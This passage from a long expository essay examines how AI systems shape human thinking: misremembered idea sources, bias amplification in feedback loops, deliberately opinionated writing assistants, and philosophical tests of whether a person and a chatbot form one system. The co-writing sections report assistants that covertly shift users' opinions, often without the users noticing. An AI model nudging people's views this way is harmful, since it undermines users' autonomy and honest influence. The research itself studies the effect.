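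They also fitted a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas behind sentences they recognised, compared with 62% for the sentences themselves. When participants had to guess, they tended to claim the idea as their own and attribute the sentence to the AI. The estimate for sentences may be too high, because people can recognise their own style in a sentence they don't remember writing. More than half of the participants said they had used clues in the writing, such as its tone or British spelling.

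### Judgements that shift towards a biased system

A system can also influence how someone judges new cases without supplying any particular idea. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied this in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" for 53% of them.

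A neural network trained on these answers judged 65% of new groups to be sad. It amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. If answers were random except that 53% were "sad", a model that always answered "sad" would match them 53% of the time, while one that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match only 50.2%. So when there is little else to learn, training for accuracy pushes a model to exaggerate the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on random answers with the same slight bias, after which it called every group sad. When they trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to add the bias, its bias was only 3 points.

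Another 50 people then judged faces with this network. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Glickman and Sharot measured the first answer, which people gave before seeing the network's, so copying could not explain a change. The share of "sad" answers averaged 49.9% before people began working with the network and 56.3% while they worked with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block.

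Working with human partners did not produce a significant shift, but those partners answered "sad" only about 55% of the time, so there was less bias to learn. Glickman and Sharot also told some people that the network was a person, and others that human answers came from an AI, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of who people thought their partner was. The table shows the average rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points.

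| Where the answers came from | People told it was an AI | People told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the stronger bias and the AI label increased the effect. People may still have reasoned well, since they had heard that the AI was trained for the task, and it is sensible to learn from a partner that seems more skilled.

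A second experiment tested whether people notice such influence. A group of 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right, working in turn with an accurate, a biased and a noisy algorithm. The biased algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points, and people's estimates rose by about 2 points. In a follow-up with only the biased algorithm, 50 people's estimates rose by 5 points.

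The accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, although they again answered before seeing its estimate. Glickman and Sharot found no difference in size between the accurate algorithm's influence and the biased one's, but people reported that the accurate one had influenced them more, so they were less aware of the influence that made their judgement worse.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that simulated AI advice reinforcing gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, while advice challenging the stereotypes reversed the bias.

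### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI writing assistant can influence both the ideas people express and the opinions they hold afterwards. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3-based assistant set up to favour one side. According to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also moved towards the side it favoured.

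Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the results. In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in education while an AI assistant suggested phrases that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote without it. Their opinions also shifted more than those of people who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, so new information alone doesn't explain the effect.

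About 30% of the participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too. People who disagreed with the suggestions were probably more likely to reject them all, which should have made a shift in this group harder to detect.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions and, weeks later, asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group. Most people who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

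The failure of the warnings suggests that a suggestion can influence people even when they know its source. The experiments did not test why opinions moved, but Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, they may infer their opinions from the text, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The second would involve a source error, since people would be treating text partly written by an AI as evidence of what they think, but the third would not require one.

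The researchers deliberately biased their assistants, so the experiments do not measure the effect of ordinary autocomplete. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, considers deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Nobody knows whether the shift lasts for months or grows with repeated use.

### Why writers still feel in control

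In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing with an opinionated assistant. A suggestion appeared whenever a writer paused for a second or two, often before the writer had worked out what to say. The writer then stopped searching for an idea and considered whether to agree with the one on the screen. Writers who accepted the suggestion often then added a personal example or changed the wording.

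This process can make a borrowed idea seem like one's own. The writer remembers deciding, recalling an experience and choosing words, all of which are real mental work. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people were least accurate about ideas with the same division of labour, where a chatbot had supplied the idea and they had developed it themselves.

Most of the writers in the interviews felt in control because they could reject or edit anything. One said the assistant had not influenced the essay, because "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". But writers could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's positive suggestions and argued against them, so even the rejected suggestions affected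 what the essay was about.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average, but finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task. The topics in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, but this correlation alone is weak evidence of influence, because an assistant that continues a writer's text will often suggest what the writer was about to say. Comparing the two assistants avoids this problem. People whose assistant criticised social media wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections.

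### What a wrong attribution does and does not show

People forgot the sources of ideas long before chatbots existed. Zindulka and colleagues cite an experiment by Joshua Landau and Richard Marsh in which people alternated between producing their own answers to word puzzles and copying material from an experimenter, and later misattributed much of the material. Others have found that people unknowingly claim one another's ideas after brainstorming, and programmers often mistake copied code for their own.

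*The AI Memory Gap* compares working with a chatbot to working alone. It has no third group that worked with another person, so it shows that using a chatbot makes sources harder to remember, but not that a chatbot causes more confusion than a colleague would. Unlike a chatbot, a colleague may remember who had the idea and object when someone else claims it.

Claiming credit for a text is also different from misremembering who wrote it, since someone may sign a paragraph knowing that a chatbot wrote it. In its review of earlier research, *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reports that Draxler and colleagues found people were more likely to claim authorship of a text when an AI had helped than when a person had. They also found that feeling like the owner of a text and claiming to be its author did not always go together.

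A person can be mistaken about where an idea came from and still endorse it for good reasons. Suppose a town planner forgets that a chatbot suggested a bus lane, but has since studied the traffic figures and can defend the proposal. Some philosophers treat this kind of endorsement as a test of whether an idea is one's own. She might instead remember that the chatbot suggested the bus lane, but accept the idea without thinking.

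But agreeing with an idea is weak evidence that someone has considered it. *Reactive Writers* found that some people accepted suggestions as long as they did not contradict the rest of the text. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested whether having to justify decisions in writing reduces uncritical use of AI suggestions. One suggestion was to add a data source to a research proposal. Of the reasons people gave for accepting it, ten were vague approval, ten were that more data would help, and only two were that this source suited the proposal. People who rejected it usually named a specific problem, such as the source being outside the topic.

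### Which experiments closed the loop

None of these experiments measured a complete loop between a person and a model of that person. Zindulka and colleagues measured only one direction, how the chatbot's contribution affected the person's memory a week later.

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, but in their experiment with faces, one group of people influenced a network, which then influenced a different group. They never retrained the network on the second group's answers. The algorithms in their experiment with dots followed fixed rules and did not learn. The results show that each link in a loop can strengthen a bias, so the bias could plausibly keep growing, but it might also have levelled off in a second round.

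The co-writing experiments contained a closed loop within a single essay. The assistant based each suggestion on the text so far, so accepting one phrase changed the next suggestion, which could influence the writer again. But the experimenters fixed the assistant's opinion in advance and measured how far people moved towards it. They did not test how much of that movement came from the assistant's responses to the writer.

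Misremembering where an idea came from could matter more when an assistant has long-term memory. Suppose a chatbot suggests that a user would be happier working alone. A month later, the user describes this as their own insight, and the software stores "prefers to work alone" in their profile. The profile now contains the chatbot's earlier guess as if it were independent evidence about the user, and later advice will reflect it. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to trace entries in real profiles back to the conversations where the ideas first appeared.

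### Displays that show where text came from

Some software records where text or ideas came from, so people do not have to rely on memory. Zindulka and colleagues describe two examples. HaLLMark keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb colours human and AI ideas differently in a diagram. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends showing a suggestion's origin when the writer is deciding whether to use it.

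A reliable record can correct a false memory if the person looks at it. Zindulka and colleagues did not test whether seeing the labels while writing also improves memory later, since participants had no access to their chat histories. HaLLMark's designers were concerned with accountability and ownership, not with improving memory.

Provenance displays also miss some kinds of influence. If a writer rejects every suggestion but changes the subject in response, the finished text contains no AI words for the software to mark. The record would show the 30% of people who accepted nothing from their assistant as having written their essays alone, although their opinions had shifted. Similarly, someone who has learned from a biased network to see sadness in faces gives each new answer without help, so the software has nothing to label.

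Researchers could test source labels by randomly assigning people to write with or without them, then measuring their opinions and their memory of sources a few weeks later. The labels might improve memory without reducing the shift in opinion. The failed warnings make that plausible, but those warnings described the assistant's general bias and did not mark individual suggestions as people read them.

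## How to test whether two coupled systems have become one

People can lose track of whose idea something was even when an observer with the chat log can still tell person and system apart. In the dynamical sense, the boundary is lost when that observer can no longer describe each of them by its own state and rules. Researchers who studied feedback in machines and animals asked similar questions decades before today's chatbots.

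### Where to draw the line in a circuit

Around 1970 the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, a leading figure in cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), asked whether the self of a blind man walking with a stick begins at the handle, at the tip or halfway up. Bateson thought the answer depended on what one wants to explain. Explaining how the man walks requires the street, the stick and the man, because bumps in the pavement affect his hand through the stick, and his next step determines what the stick touches. A boundary that cuts across any of these paths leaves his walking unexplained. When he eats lunch, the stick no longer matters. By this standard, a chatbot could be part of the system that explains how a woman writes her emails but not part of the one that explains how she cooks dinner.

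The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela argued that a living thing is a unit because it keeps producing the parts that make it up, as a cell produces its membrane. They called two systems structurally coupled if a history of repeated interaction has changed each to suit the other. Each can trigger changes in the other, but a system's own structure determines how it changes. Structural coupling therefore requires two systems, however well they fit. A chatbot doesn't produce its own parts, so the biology applies to it only loosely, but a close fit between a chatbot and a person still doesn't show that they have become one system.

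### Two numbers that move together

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much two separate systems can behave like one. Let $x$ be a person's enthusiasm for a project and $m$ the user model's estimate of it, both measured from their long-run averages. At each step, each keeps half its last value, adds 0.4 of the other's and receives an independent random shock with a variance of 1:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + 0.4\,m_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad m_{t+1} = 0.5\,m_t + 0.4\,x_t + \eta_t.$$

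Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$(x+m)_{t+1} = 0.9\,(x+m)_t + (\varepsilon_t+\eta_t), \qquad (x-m)_{t+1} = 0.1\,(x-m)_t + (\varepsilon_t-\eta_t).$$

Each step preserves 90% of the sum but only 10% of the difference, so enthusiasm that the person and model share lasts a long time, while a disagreement between them is almost gone after one step. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the sum and the difference are independent. Someone who saw only the data might therefore think the pair naturally divides into a shared level and a disagreement, neither of which belongs to the person or the model alone.

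The link also makes the person more changeable, raising the variance of $x$ from 1.33 to 3.14, because each shock comes back through the model. With the link, the correlation between $x$ and $m$ is about 0.68. This corresponds to 0.44 bits of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the model only observes, so that $m$ no longer enters the person's equation, the correlation is about 0.23 and the variance of $x$ is 1.33.

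If someone cuts the link in both directions, the correlation falls from 0.68 to 0.30 after one step, 0.09 after two and 0.02 after three. Two separate processes remain, each carrying over half its previous value at every step. While the link was in place, a forecast of the person that ignored the model would have been poor. But the person still had their own state and rule, so strong dependence alone does not make two systems one.

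### Markov blankets as edges

A conversation differs from this example in having something between the two sides, namely the messages. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what lies inside it statistically independent of what lies outside. With $\mu$ for the inside, $\eta$ now for the outside and $b$ for the blanket, *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the condition as

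$$p(\eta, \mu \mid b) = p(\eta \mid b)\,p(\mu \mid b).$$

Suppose a user's mood has a correlation of 0.8 with the tone of their message, and the tone has a correlation of 0.8 with the chatbot's estimate of the mood. If the mood affects the estimate only through the tone, the mood and the estimate have a correlation of 0.64. Among messages with the same tone, their correlation is zero, so the tone is a Markov blanket between them.

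The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988 to simplify calculations. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of his examples, in which a neighbour with tinnitus promises to phone if he hears your burglar alarm. To estimate whether he will phone, you need to know only whether the alarm is ringing and how bad his tinnitus is. It makes no difference whether a burglar or a cat set off the alarm. The blanket around the phone call consists of those two facts and is not a physical boundary.

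The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use blankets to describe what separates a living thing from its surroundings. Under Friston's free energy principle, living things survive by acting as if they were inferring the causes of what they sense. A brain's blanket consists of sensory receptors and muscles, while a bacterium's includes the cell membrane.

Friston supported this in 2013 with a simulated "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel one another at short range. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. The blanket consisted of every other particle that influenced any of the eight, that they influenced, or that influenced a particle they also influenced. On the screen, the blanket surrounded the eight like a membrane.

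Bruineberg and colleagues reply that because the forces were short-range, the blanket was bound to consist of neighbouring particles. Friston's network also left out some of the forces in the simulation, and a different threshold for counting two particles as connected would have produced a different network. They argue that conditional independence is a property of a model of a system, and that the model depends on the modeller's data and purposes. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed boundary in the world a "Friston blanket", and argue that the success of Pearl blankets does not justify belief in Friston blankets.

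In their example, the knee-jerk reflex, a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both make the same spinal neurons fire. A blanket includes anything else that directly causes the same effects as what is inside it, so the blanket around the brain's command includes the hammer, even though the hammer is not part of the patient's boundary. If a more detailed model put the tendon between the hammer and the neurons, the blanket would include the tendon instead of the hammer. Philosophers have also drawn different conclusions from the same mathematics. Jakob Hohwy takes the blanket to seal the mind off from the world, whereas Andy Clark thinks a creature can have several blankets at once and that they can shift over time.

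In a commentary, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that it is dangerous to use a statistical tool to support claims about what exists, but they see a continuum between using the tool for statistics and using it for such claims. A watershed line on a map is plausibly an intermediate case, because it is calculated and can't be found on the hillside, yet it predicts which way the rain will run. Another commentary, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022), argues that the critique is too mild, because Friston blankets would not achieve what their supporters want even if one accepted them.

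*On Bayesian mechanics*, which defends the free energy principle, argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets, and cites proofs that in a broad class of random systems the probability of finding one approaches 1 as the system grows. This answers critics who doubted that blankets are common, but it makes a blanket less useful as a test. If almost any large system contains one, finding one between a person and a chatbot, or around the pair, is no evidence of whether they are two systems or one. Someone would also have to show that one blanket matters more than the rest. Friston (2022) takes up this question of a privileged blanket in *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors*, his reply to the critique.

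Whether there is a blanket between a person and a chatbot depends on which variables the modeller includes. The two-number example has no blanket between $x$ and $m$ because it contains no third variable. If the modeller adds the complete record of messages, the record becomes a blanket, provided that nothing else connects the two. The modeller could also draw a blanket around the pair, made up of everything through which the pair and other people affect each other.

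Markov blankets have a more modest use here, which is to detect connections outside the conversation. If a person's opinions and the chatbot's estimates of them are still correlated after a researcher accounts for the whole record of the conversation, such a connection must exist.

### What information measures detect

Mutual information is symmetric in $x$ and $m$, whereas transfer entropy has a direction. In its simplest form, transfer entropy measures how much the model's latest value improves a forecast of the person's next value that already uses the person's latest value, or the same with the roles reversed. In 2020, David Krakauer and colleagues proposed treating an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. Another measure, based on this proposal, is the number of bits of information that the pair's present state provides about its next state.

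The table applies these measures to the two-number example and to four variations on it. All values are in bits.

| Arrangement | Mutual information | Transfer, model to person | Transfer, person to model | Carried forward by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each influences the other | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.21 |
| Model only observes | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| No link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No link, but correlated shocks (0.68) | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
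| No link, and correlated shocks (0.6) that reach the model one step earlier | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.60 |

A common cause can produce most of these signs without any coupling. If the same news affects a person and a chatbot that have never interacted, their mutual information can be as high as that of a pair in constant contact. Transfer entropy isn't misled when the news reaches both at once. But if the chatbot's search tool finds a story today and the person hears it tomorrow, the chatbot appears to influence the person, and more strongly than in the pair with a real link. In these examples, the pair with a real two-way link carries much more information forward in time than the others do, but a lasting shared cause, such as a long election campaign, could produce the same result.

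Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, used such measures to ask whether a person and a chatbot can merge into one individual. In the scenario behind their model, asking the machine takes less effort than examining the world. The user therefore asks more often and gets worse at working without it, while the machine learns about the world through the user. They simulated this as a game in which the user knows a lot or a little about a task, the machine has a strong or a weak underlying model, and the user's environment is complex or simple. The user learns by trial and error which prompts work.

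In one version of the simulation, the machine strongly influenced the user but changed slowly itself. Uncertainty about the state of the whole system fell, while mutual information between user and machine stayed high. Hu-Bolz and Stovold interpret this as the two becoming a cohesive unit. But the two-number example also produces high mutual information, and a cut there restores two separate processes. Hu-Bolz and Stovold also chose the strength of each influence themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the model with real data. The simulation shows how the measures respond to different kinds of coupling, but it does not show how closely real users are coupled to chatbots.

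In another version, the machine barely affected the user. Mutual information peaked early and then dropped, and nearly all the transfer entropy ran from user to machine. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic. However, transfer entropy is just as one-sided when a model only observes, and then the person behaves exactly as they would without it. A parasite harms its host, so a test for parasitism would have to measure whether the user gets worse at the task when working alone.

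One way to account for common causes is to include the environment in the calculation. Hu-Bolz and Stovold define a conditional mutual information between the user's and machine's next states, given the current states of the user, machine and environment. This removes the effect of any shared cause that the environment variable captures, but it can also remove the effect of the coupling itself. In the two-number example, the measure is zero however strong the link is, because each side influences the other only through its current value, which is already given.

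Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be modelled as part of the self, and suggest measuring how closely a person and an AI system are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions over time. But their decisions can share information without any coupling, because both may tend to choose the correct answer. Suppose a person and an AI system that have never interacted each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, make their mistakes independently, and half the correct answers are "yes". They will agree on 82% of the questions, and their answers will have 0.32 bits of mutual information per question. Gutoreva and colleagues also suggest measuring how far people's answers diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This would be more informative if the researcher varied the suggestions at random, because the correct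 answer could not then explain why people's answers followed them.

### A computer mouse that stops working

Some researchers look for signs of merging in the fine structure of a person's movements. They distinguish component-dominant systems, whose parts have fixed jobs, from interaction-dominant ones, whose parts constantly alter one another's behaviour. Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, describe an interaction-dominant system as one in which we cannot distinguish separate causal components, because its organisation arises from their interactions. This is close to the strong dynamical claim that no division into person and system describes the pair adequately.

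The proposed sign that two coupled systems have become one is pink noise, a pattern of fluctuation in which each value remains related to values from long before. In white noise, each value is independent of earlier ones. Experiments have found pink noise while people used devices that replace one sense with another (a blind person's cane is a simple example). The researchers concluded that the devices had become part of an extended cognitive system.

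Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010), in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*, tested the idea with a computer mouse. The terms in the title come from the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who observed that a skilled carpenter attends to the nail and the board and hardly notices the hammer until something goes wrong with it. In the first experiment, six students used a mouse to herd a dot that kept fleeing from the pointer, a task much like balancing a pole on a finger, while counting backwards aloud by threes. Each student did six one-minute trials while a motion tracker followed the hand. About halfway through each trial, the pointer jumped around its proper position for three seconds, then worked normally again.

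Dotov and colleagues looked for pink noise in the hand's acceleration with a method called detrended fluctuation analysis. It has four steps:

1. Add up the measurements to form a running total.
2. Cut the total into windows of $n$ measurements and fit a straight line to each window.
3. Calculate the typical distance $F(n)$ between the running total and the lines.
4. Repeat this for other values of $n$ and find the exponent $\alpha$ for which $F(n)$ grows in proportion to $n^{\alpha}$.

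Making the window four times as long doubles the typical distance for white noise, where $\alpha$ is 0.5, and quadruples it for ideal pink noise, where $\alpha$ is 1.

The exponent was clearly above 0.5 before and after the disturbance. During it, the exponent was significantly lower, though still just above 0.5. Dotov and colleagues concluded that hand and mouse had formed a single interaction-dominant system, which the fault disrupted. They had hoped for a complete switch to white noise, but argue that a partial drop fits Heidegger's account, in which a faulty tool is still partly usable.

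A second experiment tested whether the disturbance drew people's attention to the mouse. This time the disturbance lasted six seconds, and Dotov and colleagues measured how fast people counted. Among the nine people whose results they analysed, counting slowed during the disturbance and then recovered. They excluded four others because two had lost the dot and two had stopped counting and forgotten to start again. They acknowledge that counting rate measures attention only indirectly. People would probably also count more slowly if the game became harder for a reason unrelated to the mouse.

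Meacham and Prado Casanova note that cognitive scientists dispute whether pink noise indicates interaction-dominance. In 2004, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues found in three experiments on reaction times and time estimation that a mixture of a few processes with short memories could explain the apparent long-range pattern. The two-number example is such a mixture, since the person's value combines a sum that fades slowly with a difference that fades fast. Over short windows, the exponent of the person's value would be above 0.5 and would drop if someone cut the link, as happened when the mouse failed, even though each side in the example has a simple rule of its own.

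The fault made the pointer jump at random, and this could also explain the drop in the exponent. People presumably moved their hands to correct the jumps. Corrections of random errors will be partly random themselves, which would push the exponent towards 0.5 whether or not the person and the mouse had been one system. A control condition could have made the dot jump at random while the mouse worked perfectly. If the exponent fell by as much, the drop would reflect the random jumps rather than the loss of the tool.

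Dotov and colleagues also calculated the exponent over blocks of only five seconds, which is a short time in which to show long memory. The fault lasted three seconds, so every block that covered it also included at least two seconds with a working mouse, which may be why the exponent never reached 0.5. Although the experiment is good evidence that a fault in a familiar tool changes how people move, it only weakly supports the claim that person and tool had been one system.

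### Tests for a person and a chatbot

Of the three criteria, information measures would be the easiest to apply to a person and a chatbot. A researcher would need to measure both repeatedly. For the chatbot, the measurements could be dated copies of its stored memory. The person's opinions would have to come from surveys or writing done with the chatbot switched off, because replies to the chatbot already reflect what it has just said. The researcher would also need a record of the news and other events that might affect both.

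The amount of data needed depends on how strong the link is. If it were as strong as in the two-number example, about 30 weekly measurements of one person would give an 80% chance of detecting the model's influence with a conventional statistical test. If it were a quarter as strong, the researcher would need nearly 600 weeks, or more than 11 years. Combining data from many people would shorten the study, but they would all have lived through the same events, whose effects could be mistaken for the model's influence. Randomly varying the chatbot's memory or advice, as in the tests that withhold predictions, protects better against such common causes.

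Dotov and colleagues' method suits a chatbot less well, because it needs a long, regular series of data, and conversations rarely provide one when messages can be minutes apart. Writing with autocomplete is more suitable, since a computer can record the timing of every keystroke. With people's consent, researchers could replace a personalised assistant with a generic one for short, random periods and watch for changes in typing and in a second task such as counting. Comparing these people with new users would show how much of any disruption came from long use. Even a large disruption would show only that the person depends on the assistant, not that the two have become one system, just as an office may slow down when its bookkeeper is away even though the bookkeeper is a separate person.

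The strong dynamical claim needs a different test, pairing each system with a new partner. In the two-number example, the person keeps half of $x$ and adds 0.4 of the partner's value, so a rule estimated with one assistant would forecast the same person's behaviour with another. When a rule carries over like this, it is useful to treat the pair as two systems. A chatbot's rule carries over easily, because the same network with the same memory file would respond in the same way to anyone who typed the same words, apart from any deliberate randomness in its replies.

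None of the studies above tested the person's half of the pair. A researcher could estimate how quickly someone's views return to normal and how far they move towards an assistant's, then switch that person to a randomly chosen assistant and check whether the estimates predict how their views change. Companies sometimes switch their users to new models too, but usually all at once, which leaves no comparison group. If the predictions failed, the researcher would first have to rule out ordinary explanations that a better model of the person could include, such as the person trusting one assistant more than another. Treating the person and the assistant as separate systems would be in doubt only if every description of how the person changes kept failing with a new assistant, while a description of the pair as a whole succeeded.

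## Whether a system that models you can become part of you

Pairing a person with a new assistant can show how far the two behave as separate systems, but not whether the old assistant was part of the person's mind, because that also depends on what makes something part of a mind. The modern debate began with the example of a notebook, which doesn't model its owner, so applying its arguments to a system that does takes some care.

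### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers begin *The extended mind* (1998) with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second, while turning it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They count using the implant as thinking, and see no reason to describe using the button differently just because the button is outside the skull.

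"The Extended Mind" (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) proposes what philosophers call the parity principle, which holds that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking when it does something we would readily count as thinking if it happened in the head.

Their best-known example applies the idea to beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. Inga has an ordinary memory. Both hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, while Otto looks up the address and does the same. The argument runs as follows:

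1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, since people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them.
2. The stored information was a belief because of its role: it was available when she needed it and it guided what she did.
3. The entry in the notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Whether information is inside or outside the skull is not in itself a relevant difference.
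5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and the notebook is part of what makes this true.

Clark and Chalmers reject the possible objection that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address. They reply that this view adds a pointless step to the explanation of everything Otto does, as if we explained Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

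The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which four features of the case support. Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook, he can access its contents easily, he trusts them automatically, and he consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers doubt whether the last feature is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. Otto can't read the notebook in the dark, but his access needn't be perfect, since Inga can't recall much while she is asleep.

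### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a mind with being part of one. A nerve that makes a muscle contract is not part of the muscle. They joke that, on Clark's view, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician.

In their view, the case for the extended mind needs a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process mental. They propose that mental processes involve content that does not come from convention. The words "53rd Street" name a street because English speakers use them that way, whereas nobody assigned meanings to the cells in Inga's brain. They add that human memory follows psychological laws that don't apply to notebooks. They limit this claim to the tools people have now and accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond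 the head.

Clark replied to the joke that an object can be part of a thinking system without thinking itself. A single cell in the visual part of a monkey's brain doesn't think that it sees a spiral, but it can belong to a system that does. The features of Otto's case were meant to show when an object belongs to such a system, not that the object thinks. Clark also pointed out that people reason with mental images of overlapping circles, whose meaning in logic is set by convention. Adams and Aizawa answered that convention fixes what circles mean on paper, but an image in the head may get its meaning in another way.

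Clark's reply deals with the pencil, but it leaves open how closely two roles must match. In *Extended cognition and constitution*, Kirchhoff argues that appeals to a shared role lead either to "cognitive bloat", where far too much counts as part of the mind, or to an impasse over how finely to describe the role. For example, if memory is whatever stores information and supplies it on request, a public library could qualify, but Otto's notebook doesn't qualify if the description includes the way human memories fade and interfere with one another.

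On the main rival view, embedded cognition, Otto depends on his notebook, but the notebook is part of the environment that his mind uses. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* identifies this as the difference between the two positions. Both positions predict that Otto will get lost without the notebook, so taking it away can't show which is right.

The same problem affects evidence about AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an observational study of experienced doctors who used AI to look for growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before AI became routine and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The two groups of patients differed, so the doctors may not have lost any skill. A loss of skill would show that they had come to depend on the AI, which both views allow.

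In *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, Biempica (2026) uses a criterion called mutual manipulability to ask when AI is part of thinking. As philosophers of science usually state it, something is part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and putting the mechanism to work changes what that part does. A researcher could edit an assistant's memory to see whether the user's decisions change, then give the user a decision to make and see whether the assistant uses its memory. Many closed loops would pass this test, but so might a conversation with a bank adviser, because altering the adviser's notes could change the customer's decision, and the customer's question sets the adviser to work. Anyone who thinks the adviser is not part of the customer's mind needs to add another condition.

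### An assistant that keeps notes about its user

An assistant may store both facts a user asks it to remember, such as a dentist's appointment, and inferences it makes about the user, such as a preference for working alone. The table applies the features of Otto's case to both kinds of entry.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | Appointment the user asked it to store | Trait the software inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
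| Consulted whenever relevant | Yes | Yes, if the user relies on it for appointments | By the software, but perhaps never by the user |
| Easy to get at | Yes | Yes, while the service works | Only if the software shows it |
| Trusted automatically | Yes | Usually | The user may not know it exists |
| Accepted in the past | Yes, when he wrote it | Yes | Not unless the user stated or approved it |

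The appointment is a good modern version of the museum's address. The inferred trait, by contrast, guides what the assistant says and reaches the user only as advice. If it counted as the user's belief, she would already believe that she prefers working alone, even if the thought had never occurred to her. The part of an assistant that models its user therefore tends to have the weakest claim to be part of the user's mind.

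A defender of the extended mind could reply that Inga's brain also contains habits and aversions she has never consciously accepted. By the parity principle, an inferred trait that reliably steers someone might count as a disposition, even if it isn't a belief. But Inga's aversions act directly on her choices, while the assistant usually has to make a suggestion she can refuse.

The reply is stronger for software that contributes before the person has finished forming an intention. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) calls the result "midtention", a hybrid kind of agency, and uses writing and drawing as its main examples. It describes this as more intimate than earlier forms of extension. An autocomplete that supplies the second half of a thought is closer to thinking than a stored address is, but it may still be an outside influence, like an old friend who finishes your sentences.

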